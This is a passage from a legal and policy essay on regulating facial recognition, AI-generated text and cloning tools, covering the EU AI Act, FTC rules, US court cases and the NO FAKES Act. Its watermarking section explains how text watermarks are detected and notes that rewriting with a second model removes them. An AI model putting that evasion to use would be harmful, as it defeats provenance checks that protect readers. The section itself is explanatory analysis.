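The government now wants Parliament to set the limits. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, promises a statute, a code of practice for the police, a separate code for businesses such as shops, and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against forces that break the rules. The police would be allowed to use the technology only where they believe wanted people could be present. With a long enough watchlist, that is true of most of central London on most days, so the test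 will restrict little unless the statute adds to it. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) welcomed the plan but asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality. As of 17 November, the bill had not reached Parliament.

The Home Office has been widening its own use of facial recognition. Immigration Enforcement, its branch for removing people without a right to stay, began with a trial at a port in late 2025. The next version of its rules, the Home Office's *IE Facial Recognition Policy V2.0*, covered people who return in breach of a deportation order and people wanted on a warrant for immigration crimes. By October 2026 the policy also covered administrative immigration enforcement, which involves no suspected crime, according to The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration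 facial recognition; groups object* (2026). Big Brother Watch called this a difference in kind. The3million, which represents EU citizens in Britain, pointed to past errors in the immigration records officials would use to compile the watchlists. In November IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026) reported that the Home Office was considering cameras at transport hubs and public events.

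Each version of the policy named its purposes, so the public could see how they changed. The policy also forbids officers to act on an automated alert alone. But the ministry that wanted the wider purpose also wrote the policy, and could change it without a vote.

### When a company changes the purpose

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that changes the intended purpose of a system on the market so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. Suppose a cinema buys drowsiness-detection software made for cars and uses it to find out when audiences get bored. Boredom is an emotion, so the system is now high-risk, and the cinema has to assess its risks, write the technical documentation and have it checked for conformity with the Act. The original supplier is no longer responsible for the cinema's version. Article 25 also applies to general-purpose systems, so a firm that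 uses an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants can become the provider of a high-risk recruitment system, possibly without realizing it.

The former provider must give the new one the information and technical access it needs, unless it clearly said that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception is fair to a supplier that never expected cinemas to use its system, but it also encourages vendors to avoid the duty by adding a standard sentence to their terms.

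It is less clear what counts as changing the intended purpose. The Act defines that purpose by what the provider says, and the cinema has not changed the supplier's instructions. On a narrow reading, the cinema has ignored those instructions without changing the purpose. It would then escape most of the high-risk duties, because the Act requires deployers to follow the instructions only for systems that are already high-risk. The broader reading, that a new use is enough to change the purpose, makes better sense of the article. Courts are unlikely to settle the question soon, because the high-risk duties have not started yet.

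### Checking the declared purpose

The main weakness of purpose-based rules is that the regulated party usually declares the purpose. A vendor avoids a great deal of paperwork if its system is not classed as high-risk, and a police force or a shop can describe nearly any search as security. Regulators therefore look for evidence of purpose that the regulated party cannot choose as freely.

Advertising is the easiest evidence of purpose to get. The AI Act counts sales material as part of the intended purpose, so a vendor cannot rely on a manual that rules out monitoring employees if its salespeople pitch the software to personnel departments. US drug and medical device law has long worked this way. The Food and Drug Administration judges a product's intended use by the seller's "objective intent", which it can infer from adverts, the product's design and how the company distributes it. A seller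 cannot avoid regulation by printing a disclaimer on something it promotes as a treatment.

A system's design can be better evidence of its purpose than the company's statements, because features cost money to build. Emotion software that ranks named employees was not made to measure customer satisfaction. The NameTag code in Meta's app was also evidence of purpose, whatever the company said in public. The EU's ban on scraping faces to build a database applies even when face recognition is not the database's only purpose.

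Logs record what a user did. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to generate them automatically, and deployers to store them for at least six months. For remote biometric identification, the log must show when the system was in use, which database it searched, which images led to a match and who checked the results. An inspector who finds that a shop's security system searched a list of loyalty-card holders has good evidence that the shop used it for something other than security.

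However, a log does not show why somebody was on the list. To find that out, an inspector needs a record of the reasons, written before the search, such as the form on which London officers name the offences they are looking for and get a superior's approval.

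## Generated text: deception and disclosure

Consent works as a legal test for faces and voices because each belongs to a person who can refuse. Generated text usually involves no such person. Even if a customer asks a chatbot to write a review in the style of a famous critic, the critic has little to object to, because copyright protects the sentences an author wrote but lets anyone imitate the style. The NO FAKES Act, the US bill on digital replicas, would cover only voices and visual likenesses. The critic would have a claim if the chatbot reproduced whole passages, or if somebody published the review under the critic's name.

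Laws on generated text therefore mostly depend on whether the text misleads readers and whether someone takes responsibility for it.

Suppose a customer buys a kettle, likes it and asks a chatbot to turn a few notes into a review. The company that sells the kettle asks the same chatbot for 500 reviews from buyers who do not exist. Some of the 500 may match the customer's review almost word for word.

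### Fake reviews and false senders

The *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, separates the two cases by facts about the buyer. It has been in force since 21 October 2024. According to NutraIngredients-USA's *FTC announces Final Rule banning fake reviews and testimonials* (2024), companies may not create or sell reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product or dealt with the business, or what that experience was like. The 500 reviews break the rule because their reviewers don't exist. If the seller had signed them with the names of real people who never bought a kettle, they would still break it because those people had no experience to report. The customer's review misrepresents none of these facts.

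The rule applies equally to text from people and from models, as FBT Gibbons' *FTC's New Rule on Consumer Reviews* points out. A seller that hired a copywriter to write the 500 reviews would also break it, and the FTC does not have to prove that a model wrote the reviews. A seller that bought them from a marketing agency would be liable if it knew or should have known that they were fake.

Fake reviews were already illegal under the FTC's general ban on deceptive practices. In 2021 the Supreme Court took away the agency's usual way of recovering money in court, but a rule specifically banning fake reviews lets it seek refunds for consumers again. WilmerHale's *FTC Finalizes Rule Banning Fake Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) put the civil penalty for knowing violators at up to $51,744 per violation. If each review counts as one violation, the kettle seller could face a penalty of up to about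 $25.9 million, although a court could set a far lower sum.

The rule also covers some reviews by people who exist:

| What the seller does | Under the FTC rule |
|---|---|
| Orders 500 reviews from invented buyers | Forbidden, whether a person or a model writes them |
| Pays real buyers for five-star reviews | Forbidden, because the payment depends on the opinion |
| Offers all buyers a discount for a review, good or bad | Not forbidden by this rule |
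| Has a manager post a review without mentioning the job | Forbidden |
| Offers buyers a chatbot that helps them word their reviews | Not forbidden if the reviews match their experience |

In the last case, the review can become false without anyone intending it, for example if the customer's notes mention only that the kettle boils fast and the chatbot adds that it survived a fall. The rule binds businesses, so the customer would not be liable under it. The Federal Trade Commission has instead pursued Rytr, a company whose writing service allegedly invented such details.

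A separate FTC rule, in force since April 2024, forbids posing as a business or government body, or falsely claiming a connection with one. Suppose the kettle seller has the chatbot write to customers who complained, posing as the marketplace's trust department and threatening to close their accounts. The seller would break this rule even if everything else in the letter were true. The rule does not cover the 500 reviews, because an invented buyer is neither a business nor a government body. As adopted, it also does not cover posing as a private person, such as a grandchild who needs bail money, though the FTC proposed adding individuals when it adopted the rule in February 2024.

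### California's bot law

California regulated automated accounts in 2019, three years before ChatGPT appeared. Its bot law makes it unlawful to use a bot to communicate with someone in California online under these conditions:

- The user intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity.
- The purpose is to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication.
- The user does this to encourage a sale or to influence a vote in an election.

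Anyone who clearly discloses that the account is a bot is safe from liability.

If the kettle seller runs 500 accounts with a script that posts the reviews and answers shoppers' questions, all the conditions are probably met. If an employee pastes in the same reviews by hand, the accounts are not bots, because the law defines a bot as an account whose activity comes almost entirely from something other than a person. The seller could also let customers think that Anna, a chatbot on its website, is human. This does not break the law as long as Anna gives correct delivery times and prices, because the seller deceives nobody about the content.

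The law therefore prohibits little that general consumer law doesn't already prohibit, and it is harder to enforce because the authorities have to prove the seller's intent. California left the intent requirement out of a newer law on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. Since January 2026, operators have had to disclose that a companion chatbot is artificial whenever a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human.

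### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act starts from how a text came about, whether or not it deceives anyone. Article 50 of the Act contains three duties that matter for text:

| Duty | Who has it | In force since | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | Provider | 2 August 2026 | The fact is obvious |
| Mark output so that software can detect it | Provider | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones | Standard editing and minor changes |
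| Label published text on matters of public interest | Deployer | 2 August 2026 | A person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility |

Article 50 also exempts certain systems that the law authorises for fighting crime. The later date in the second row, which gave older systems time to adapt, passed this week (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Fines for violations can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms.

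The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, explain what the duties mean in practice. They do not bind the courts, but the authorities that enforce Article 50 will probably follow them.

Under the guidelines, the seller's chatbot Anna would have to introduce itself as an AI system at the start of a conversation. A sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is calling Anna an "assistant" or saying that the website's services use AI. One prominent notice usually suffices, but the European Commission expects reminders where people may form attachments or receive advice on money or health. Anna must also confirm that it is an AI if a customer asks. The narrow exception for obvious cases covers a coding tool that only professional developers can use, but not a shop's help desk, even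 though most people know that help desks use chatbots.

Under the guidelines, agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks such as booking or negotiating, must disclose both that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act. Article 50 itself mentions only that people are dealing with an AI system, so a court might not accept the second requirement. The addition is sensible, because someone who receives an offer from an agent needs to know who would have to honor it.

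### Polishing, rewriting and publishing

The duty to mark output depends on how much the model contributed. If a customer writes a kettle review and a chatbot only corrects its grammar or translates it, the review needs no mark. If the chatbot writes the review from notes, or changes the style, structure and meaning of a draft, the review needs one. The European Commission also says summaries need a mark, but exempts source code and outputs of only a few words.

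The seller's 500 reviews need the same mark as the customer's, since the chatbot wrote both. The mark would show that a model wrote the kettle reviews, but not which of them came from a buyer.

The labelling duty helps even less here. It does not apply to the customer, whose use is purely personal, and it applies to businesses only when they publish text to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, public health or consumer safety. The guidelines exclude ordinary advertisements and product descriptions, and a fake product review is hardly closer to public debate than an advertisement. A marketplace that only hosts the reviews has no duty under Article 50, although the Commission encourages it to preserve any marks and labels.

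If the seller publishes a generated blog article claiming that its kettle protects families from contaminated water, it must label the article as AI-generated. It can omit the label if a competent person reviews the substance, including the facts, and a named person or company takes legal responsibility for publication. A spelling check or a review by another AI system does not count. The exception no longer applies if the model makes substantive changes after the human review.

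This exception depends on who is responsible for the text rather than who wrote it. An editor who has checked a generated article and can be sued over it protects readers better than a label would. However, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the editor checked it. Under the EU's code of practice, companies without an established editorial process need a written policy, staff to carry it out and a named person in charge, but they do not have to document the review of each text.

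The 500 reviews are illegal in the EU because, since May 2022, EU consumer law has listed submitting false consumer reviews, or commissioning someone else to submit them, among the practices that are unfair in all circumstances. Like the FTC rule, this ban applies regardless of who or what wrote the reviews.

### How reliably text can be marked

Picture files and Word documents can carry a signed note about their origin. A review pasted into a web form loses any such note, so a mark has to be in the choice of words. A language model writes by repeatedly picking the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Before each pick, the watermarking system uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary randomly into two halves, usually called green and red, and makes the green tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the difference, but a detector with the key can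 repeat the divisions and count the green tokens.

Ordinary text contains about half green tokens by chance. For a text of $T$ tokens with $G$ green ones, the detector computes how far the count lies above that average, in standard deviations:

$$z = \frac{G - T/2}{\sqrt{T}/2}$$

If the watermark raises the green share to 70 percent, $z$ is $0.4\sqrt{T}$, which grows with the length of the text. A detector that flags everything with at least 70 percent green tokens would then catch roughly half of the marked texts and wrongly flag this many ordinary ones:

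| Length in tokens | Approximate English words | Ordinary texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38 | 1 in 300 |
| 100 | 75 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 200 | 150 | 1 in 130 million |

These figures assume ideal conditions. A model that has to quote a law or list the kettle's dimensions has little choice of words, so the watermark is weaker. Rewriting also removes it. Replacing half the words in a 200-token text lowers the green share to about 60 percent, and a detector with a threshold low enough to catch that would wrongly flag about 1 in 350 ordinary texts. A second model without a watermark can rewrite the whole text in a few seconds.

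*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which the EU published in June 2026, sets out how companies can comply. Free-form text of more than 200 tokens must carry a watermark, even though the drafters accept that the watermark may be less reliable than in very long text. Very short text needs none because, according to the first draft of the code, *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), marking it would reduce its quality. A model with few words to choose from would have to favour the green ones heavily.

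Most kettle reviews are under 150 words, so the watermark would rarely be detectable in a single one. A detector could recognise it with near certainty by pooling the 500 reviews, which would contain 25,000 tokens if they averaged 50 each. The seller could prevent this by having another model rewrite the reviews. Even if detected, the watermark would be ambiguous evidence, since 500 honest customers who all used a chatbot would produce the same signal.

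The code's signatories must normally offer their detectors to the public free of charge, but they may restrict the detector for free-form text to verified experts, because weak results could mislead people. The listed experts include regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, but not marketplaces, which would have to argue that they have a legitimate need. Companies may also log their models' output and compare suspicious texts with it, which would work for short reviews. But Bontcheva and colleagues leave logging optional, for privacy reasons, and give users control over what the company logs, so a seller who planned to post fake reviews would presumably switch it off.

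Signing the code is voluntary but makes it easier to prove compliance. The European Commission (2026) reported about 190 signatories by the end of July. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the part on marking. xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the Commission's list, but the legal duty also applies to them if they offer their systems in the EU.

### The free-speech limit in the United States

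The First Amendment restricts what American legislators can do about deceptive text. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that treat speech differently according to its content. Few laws survive this test, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it.

*Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, concerned AI-generated content. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, a political satirist, posted a video labelled as parody in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice claimed to be "the ultimate diversity hire". In September California passed AB 2839, which prohibited materially deceptive audio and video about candidates, election officials and voting equipment if it was likely to cause certain kinds of harm. Anyone who received such content could sue. Kohls challenged the law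 the day it passed, and other plaintiffs, including the satirical site The Babylon Bee, joined him.

California argued that the law covered only material that passes for an authentic record of events, and that it allowed parody with a disclaimer. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, supported the state, according to the Cyberlaw Clinic's *Clinic Represents EPIC in Election Deepfake Case* (2025). Judge John Mendez struck the law down on 29 August 2025. He accepted that protecting elections from deepfakes is a compelling interest, but found that the law was vague and that California had not chosen the least restrictive means. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by Kohls's lawyers, the judge pointed to fact-checking and counter-speech as alternatives, and held that requiring a disclaimer would "kill the joke".

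A better draft could avoid some of the flaws the court found. AB 2839 punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one, and it let candidates and broadcasters use disclaimers where other speakers faced a ban. The judge's treatment of fraud is a more general obstacle to such laws. Governments may punish fraud without meeting the strict test, but fraud requires that somebody relied on the falsehood and suffered actual injury. AB 2839 required neither, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held that an intent to deceive and manipulate could not substitute for them.

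The same judge had already struck down a companion law, AB 2655, which would have required large platforms to block such content. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports that the ruling rested on Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. California appealed, and the two sides filed briefs on AB 2655 in January and March 2026.

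AB 2839 covered only audio and video, but its problems would be worse in a law on text, because most political argument takes place in text. Most of the judge's objections would apply to a ban on deceptive political text, such as 500 letters attacking the mayor that the kettle seller wrote in the names of invented residents. The part of California's bot law that concerns votes looks vulnerable too. It is better drafted than AB 2839 because it treats all sides alike and lets speakers avoid liability by disclosing the bot, but it singles out elections and applies even if nobody was harmed. Legislators can more safely ban lies about how to vote, since the Supreme Court remarked in 2018 that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures.

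The 500 kettle reviews get no such protection, because American courts do not protect misleading commercial speech. Courts are also more willing to let governments require factual disclosures from sellers than from political speakers. The FTC rule and a duty to identify a shop's chatbot are therefore much safer legally than any general duty to label AI-written text. Article 50's labeling requirement for text on public affairs would probably face strict scrutiny in an American court.

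### Disclosure duties or bans on deception

A duty to disclose is easier to enforce than a ban on deception. An inspector can open a chat with Anna and see within a minute whether it identifies itself as a chatbot, without proving what the seller intended or whether Anna's answers are true. Disclosure also suits cases where people care whether a human is present. Someone who confides in a companion chatbot, or accepts an apology from customer service, may decide differently after learning that no person is involved.

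Shoppers reading a review want to know whether the writer bought the product and what happened. A label or watermark shows only that a model generated the wording. Labelling also burdens mainly honest people, who will leave the label in place, while a seller willing to invent 500 customers will readily remove it. Once shoppers get used to labels, an unlabelled fake may look more trustworthy than before.

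A ban on deception addresses the harm directly and does not become outdated when models improve. But somebody has to find the lie and prove it, usually after people have bought the product. For reviews, the best evidence is in the marketplace's records, which show whether a reviewer ever placed an order. A dishonest seller can stage purchases, but staging 500 leaves traces and costs far more than rewriting 500 reviews, which costs almost nothing.

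Order records can be better evidence of a fake review than a watermark. A marketplace that deleted every review with a detectable watermark would remove a long, careful review that a customer wrote with a chatbot, but keep most of a seller's 500 fake reviews, because each is too short to test. If the marketplace checked reviewers against its orders, it would keep the customer's review and remove the seller's.

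## When the tool itself is unlawful

A seller who posts 500 invented reviews breaks the law, but the company that supplied the chatbot that wrote them usually does not. Almost any tool can be misused, and courts are reluctant to blame a supplier for what a customer does later. But suppliers are fewer than customers and easier to find, so victims often want to stop misuse by acting against suppliers. American courts and legislators developed rules for when a supplier is at fault through disputes over video recorders, hidden microphones and file-sharing software. Legislators are now applying the same ideas to voice cloning.

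### Video recorders and file-sharing software

Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, an early video recorder, because its owners copied the studios' programmes from television. An appeals court found Sony liable, reasoning that people bought the machine mainly to copy television programmes, virtually all of which were copyrighted. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision.

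The Court took its reasoning from patent law. A company that sells a component for someone else's patented machine is liable only if the component is specially adapted to that machine and has no substantial other use. Under a broader rule, the patent's owner could control the sale of ordinary goods. Universal and Disney would have gained a similar power over video recorders, although they owned well under 10 percent of what was on television. Other owners didn't mind home recording. Fred Rogers, producer of the children's programme *Mister Rogers' Neighborhood*, testified that it was a service to families whose children could not watch at the scheduled time. The Court held that recording a programme to watch later was lawful even without the owner's permission. It concluded that copying equipment need only be "capable of substantial noninfringing uses" to be sold lawfully, and left open how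 much lawful use counts as substantial.

*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) concerned two companies, Grokster and StreamCast, that gave away file-sharing software. A study for the film and music industries found that copyright covered nearly 90 percent of the files on one of the networks. The lower courts had cleared the companies under the Betamax rule because people could also use the software to share uncopyrighted material, such as Shakespeare's plays, and the companies had no central record of what people copied.

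The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that the Betamax rule only prevents courts from inferring bad intent from the product alone. If other evidence shows that a company distributed its product to promote infringement, the company is liable for the infringement that follows. There was plenty of such evidence. StreamCast had drafted an advert calling its software the "#1 alternative to Napster", after a file-sharing service that copyright owners had sued. Grokster sent users a newsletter about the popular copyrighted works they could get, and both companies helped users who asked about playing copyrighted films.

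Neither company had tried to filter out copyrighted files, and both sold advertising, so they earned more when people copied more. The Court said these facts supported the other evidence, but neither would prove unlawful intent alone. Ordinary technical support or knowing that many customers break the law would not prove it either. The justices sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether 10 percent lawful use was substantial.

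### Cox v. Sony

In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), Sony was on the other side. Its music company and other copyright owners had sued Cox, an internet provider with about 6 million subscribers, for continuing to serve people who shared music illegally. Over roughly two years, a firm working for the music industry had sent Cox 163,148 notices, each identifying a connection used for illegal copying. Cox sent warnings and suspended accounts, but it permanently cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, while it cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

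The Supreme Court heard the case in December 2025 and ruled unanimously for Cox on 25 March 2026. Seven justices held that a provider contributes to a customer's infringement only if it intended people to use its service that way. A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing either that the provider encouraged infringement, as in *Grokster*, or that the service is "tailored to" infringement, meaning that it has no substantial lawful use. Knowing about the infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough.

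Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had ruled out other grounds for liability without good reason. In her view, a person who gives someone a gun, certain that they will shoot somebody, can be found to have intended to help. Under the majority's rule, she wrote, a provider could sell an internet connection without risking liability to a customer who explains that their last provider cut them off for years of piracy.

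Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, writes that the Supreme Court appears to have rejected a standard that lower courts had long used, which made people liable if they knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), copyright owners will now find it harder to sue AI companies over what users generate. Mann, in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement*, can imagine the decision coming up in disputes over AI systems that misbehave without having been designed to.

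Despite the ruling, an AI company could be liable for its own copying or, under a separate doctrine, for other people's infringement if it profits directly from it and could supervise and stop it. The ruling applies only to copyright, where courts had developed the rules on supplier liability because the statute has none. The majority pointed out that when Congress wants to make one party liable for another's acts, it normally says so expressly.

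### Hidden microphones and digital locks

Since 1968, Congress has made it a crime to make, possess, ship or advertise a device whose design makes it primarily useful for secretly intercepting communications. A person who ships one must know, or have reason to know, that its design makes it primarily useful for that purpose. The penalty is up to five years in prison. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Scope of 18 U.S.C § 2512 Prohibitions* gives as examples a transmitter shaped like a martini olive and microphones disguised as a cuff link, a stapler or a pack of cigarettes. The ban does not cover the directional microphones that broadcasters use at sports events, although these can pick up sound from much further away. Congress therefore judged devices by what their design is useful for, and a disguise is of little use to someone recording openly.

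The rule on adverts is stricter. A shop may sell an ordinary voice recorder, but it commits a crime if it advertises the recorder for secret interception, even if the recordings would be legal because one person in the conversation agreed to them.

Congress passed a similar rule for digital locks in 1998. Film and game companies use encryption and other technical measures to control access to their works, and some people sell software that defeats them. Section 1201 of the *Copyright Law of the United States* forbids supplying a tool that meets any one of these tests:

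- Design: the tool's primary purpose is to get round a digital lock.
- Use: the tool has only limited commercially significant uses apart from that.
- Marketing: the supplier, or somebody working with the supplier and with its knowledge, markets the tool for that purpose.

This is stricter than the Betamax rule because meeting any one of the tests makes a tool unlawful. A lock-breaking program remains unlawful even if its supplier finds a secondary lawful use for it. In 2004 a federal court in California applied the section to 321 Studios, which sold software for copying DVDs, and held that it did not matter whether customers made lawful backups. The section also covers any "component, or part" of a product, so putting a lock-breaking feature in a larger program does not make it lawful.

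The authorities can also enforce the bans on interception devices and lock-breaking tools when nobody has used the tool. In a case like *Grokster*, by contrast, the copyright owner has to show that users infringed.

### Tennessee's rule on cloning tools

Tennessee's ELVIS Act applied this approach to voice cloning in 2024. It makes people liable for distributing an algorithm, software or another tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce someone's voice or likeness without authorisation. It has no separate marketing test, although a court would presumably treat adverts as evidence of purpose.

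The word "function" makes the act harder to predict than the rule on digital locks, because a tool's function could depend on what customers do with it, while its purpose depends on what its maker intended. Whether a general voice-cloning service produces authorised clones depends on who uploads the samples. A judge who looked at the service's design would probably clear it, but one who found that most of its clones lacked consent might not.

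### The tool clause in the NO FAKES Act

The bill that Ted Cruz blocked in September, the NO FAKES Act, borrows its structure from the rule on digital locks. The committee's text, published by the U.S. Senate, would make anyone liable who offers the public a product or service that meets a design test, a use test or a marketing test. The main phrases are these:

- "Primarily designed" refers to the main aim of the design. A developer's choice of training recordings and built-in voices would be good evidence of it.
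- "Specifically identified individual" appears in all three tests. The 1998 rule covers tools for breaking digital locks in general, but this bill would not cover tools for copying voices in general. The tool has to be aimed at one or more particular people.
- "Without the authorization" refers to the individual, the right holder or "the law". A tool with a licence from the singer is therefore lawful, and the mention of the law presumably leaves room for satire and other uses that need no consent.
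- "Limited commercially significant purpose or use" means that a token alternative does not help. The supplier needs another use that matters commercially.
- "Marketed, advertised, or otherwise promoted" includes promotion by a partner, if the supplier knows about it. A customer's enthusiastic video would not count if the company had nothing to do with it.

As with replicas, a supplier that is not an online service would be liable only if it knew that its product fitted this description or deliberately avoided finding out. A platform that carries other people's tools would become liable only after it received a proper notice or a court order, or if it deliberately avoided receiving one. Minimum damages would be the same as for a replica, $5,000 for individuals and $25,000 for most companies, but counted per product. A supplier would instead owe the victim's losses plus its own profits if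 that total were higher. An online service that made no good-faith effort to follow the bill's procedures would owe at least $750,000.

The bill also gives suppliers whose tools pass all three tests a safe harbour from direct and indirect liability for the replicas that users publish. If a fraudster used a general cloning service to release a fake song by a well-known singer, the singer could sue the fraudster but not the service, even if she had complained about the same customer many times. The protection covers only the supply of the tool, so a service that published the song in its own online gallery could still be liable.

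The phrase "specifically identified" would make the bill more lenient than *Grokster* in one respect. In a copyright case, advertising an app with the slogan "Clone anyone, no permission needed" would be strong evidence that the company encouraged infringement. Under the bill, the company would probably pass the marketing test and keep the safe harbour because the slogan names nobody. The committee could fix this by removing "specifically identified" from the marketing test alone, which would still protect general tools whose makers did not advertise them for cloning without consent.

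The safe harbour would not protect a supplier in Tennessee. It applies only to liability under the federal bill, which would leave Tennessee's older act in force. A developer confident of passing the federal tests would still have to consider how a Tennessee judge might interpret "function".

### Three voice products

Comparing three products that might run on the same speech model makes the difference between the tests clearer. None of the people whose voices they imitate has given a licence.

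| | A general model that clones any voice from a sample | An app that advertises 40 named celebrities' voices | A published model tuned to one named singer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for a specific person's replica? | No | Probably | Yes |
| Little other use? | No, it can narrate books and serve people who have lost their voice | Depends on what else the app offers | Yes |
| Marketed for that replica? | No | Yes | Yes, if the singer's name is on the download page |
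| Result under the NO FAKES Act | Lawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |

The developer of the general model could still fail the marketing test through carelessness. If its launch video featured an unlicensed clone of a famous actor's voice, the actor could argue that the company had marketed the model for producing that voice. The developer would do better to use the voices of its own staff, with their written consent.

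The app's maker would be liable even if it had bought access to the general model from another company. That company would normally remain protected, because its model can speak in any voice. The 40 celebrities could each sue, and if a court awarded each the $25,000 minimum, the maker would owe $1 million. If the maker licensed 39 of the voices, the app would no longer be primarily designed for unauthorised replicas. Advertising the remaining voice could still make the app unlawful, because a replica of one person is enough to meet the marketing test.

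The case would be harder without the names, as with the two voice actors whose clones Lovo allegedly sold under invented names. A court would have to decide whether the voice belongs to a "specifically identified" individual if the company knows whose it is but its customers do not.

The tuned model fits the clause best. It is a copy of the general model trained further on the singer's recordings, and it has hardly any use except to sound like her. A fan who published it for free would be liable for at least $5,000. But the clause would do little to stop the cloning, because modern speech models need only a few seconds of audio. A fan could instead point people to the general model and an interview with the singer, which are both lawful and together produce much the same voice.

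### The Rytr case

In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission accused Rytr, the company behind an AI writing service, of breaking the general federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices. According to the complaint, the service's feature for writing testimonials and reviews added specific details unrelated to what the user had typed, so anyone who copied and posted such a review would almost certainly be publishing something false.

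The complaint alleged that Rytr gave its subscribers the means to deceive people, not that it posted any reviews itself. It also alleged that it was unfair to offer a product likely to flood the market with fake reviews, and that the feature had no legitimate use, or almost none. Rytr settled, and in December 2024 the commissioners voted 3 to 2 for a final order that barred it from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews, or promoted for that purpose. Rytr could still sell its general writing tool.

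Andrew Ferguson, one of the two dissenters, was the FTC's chairman by July 2025, when President Trump told the agency in his AI Action Plan to review orders that burden AI innovation. In December 2025 the FTC set the Rytr order aside by 2 votes to 0, with the company's consent. It argued that the 2024 complaint had never described a violation of the law, and relied on no new facts about Rytr.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists three situations in which courts or the Commission have held suppliers responsible for giving others the means to deceive:

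| The supplier | Why this did not fit Rytr, according to the 2025 order |
|---|---|
| Provides deceptive marketing material | Rytr created none itself, and the complaint did not allege that customers had actually used a fake review |
| Sells something inherently deceptive | The service had honest uses, such as writing a first draft that the customer edits |
| Knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will break the law | Some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew of any unlawful use |

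The Commission also rejected the unfairness claim. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. The Commission concluded that the complaint had shown no such injury and had dismissed the feature's benefits without evidence. In his 2024 dissent, Ferguson argued that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils, printers and billboards, since people can use them to spread false adverts.

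The 2025 order is right about the evidence. The Commission could have looked for Rytr's text on shopping websites, and a few matches would have made its complaint much stronger. Its comparison of Rytr with a pencil is less convincing, because a pencil does not make up facts. An honest customer has to notice and delete the invented details, and the feature attracts people who want to save effort. The order also discusses the heaviest users only briefly. A subscriber who generates thousands of reviews is unlikely to be describing thousands of purchases, so Rytr had at least some reason to be suspicious.

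However, the 2024 remedy went further than the problem required. The Commission could have ordered Rytr to write reviews only from facts the user supplied and to limit how many each account could generate. Honest customers could then have kept the feature, which would have been much less useful to sellers of fake reviews.

No court has ruled on either position, because Rytr consented to both orders. Under the 2025 order's account of the law, a supplier can still be liable if it knows a particular customer will deceive people. Consumer law is stricter here than copyright law after *Cox*, where such knowledge is not enough for liability.

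### How a general model passes

The tests on design, use and marketing all concern what a tool is for, so a general model passes them however often people misuse it. Suppose people make 10 million voice clones a month with one model, 95 percent of them without consent. The other 500,000 are still a substantial lawful use on almost any reading. The developer would not have to add a filter or act on complaints, even if it received as many as Cox did. It would only have to avoid advertising the misuse. A developer can even reduce its legal risk by making its model more general, although this does not make the model harder to misuse.

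There are good reasons for this leniency. If a tool became unlawful once misuse passed a certain share of its use, its maker could not know at release whether it was legal, because customers could make it illegal later through no fault of the maker. A company might then hold back a useful product or screen every customer, even for a word processor.

But the Betamax rule comes from a case in which, as the Supreme Court noted, Sony's only contact with the owners of its recorders was at the moment of sale. A company that runs a cloning model on its own servers processes every request and could refuse some of them, yet the NO FAKES safe harbour would treat it like the maker of a video recorder. To hold such a company responsible, legislators would have to judge it by the precautions it took against foreseeable misuse, as the EU has begun to do for tools that generate intimate images.

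## The duty to prevent foreseeable misuse: intimate-image generators

Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The same picture is lawful if the person in it agreed. Purpose matters too, because nobody may sell a system meant for unlawful pictures. If a general image generator could foreseeably produce such pictures, its provider must take adequate precautions, even if it never intended that use. American law hardly places this duty on suppliers.

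### The Grok images

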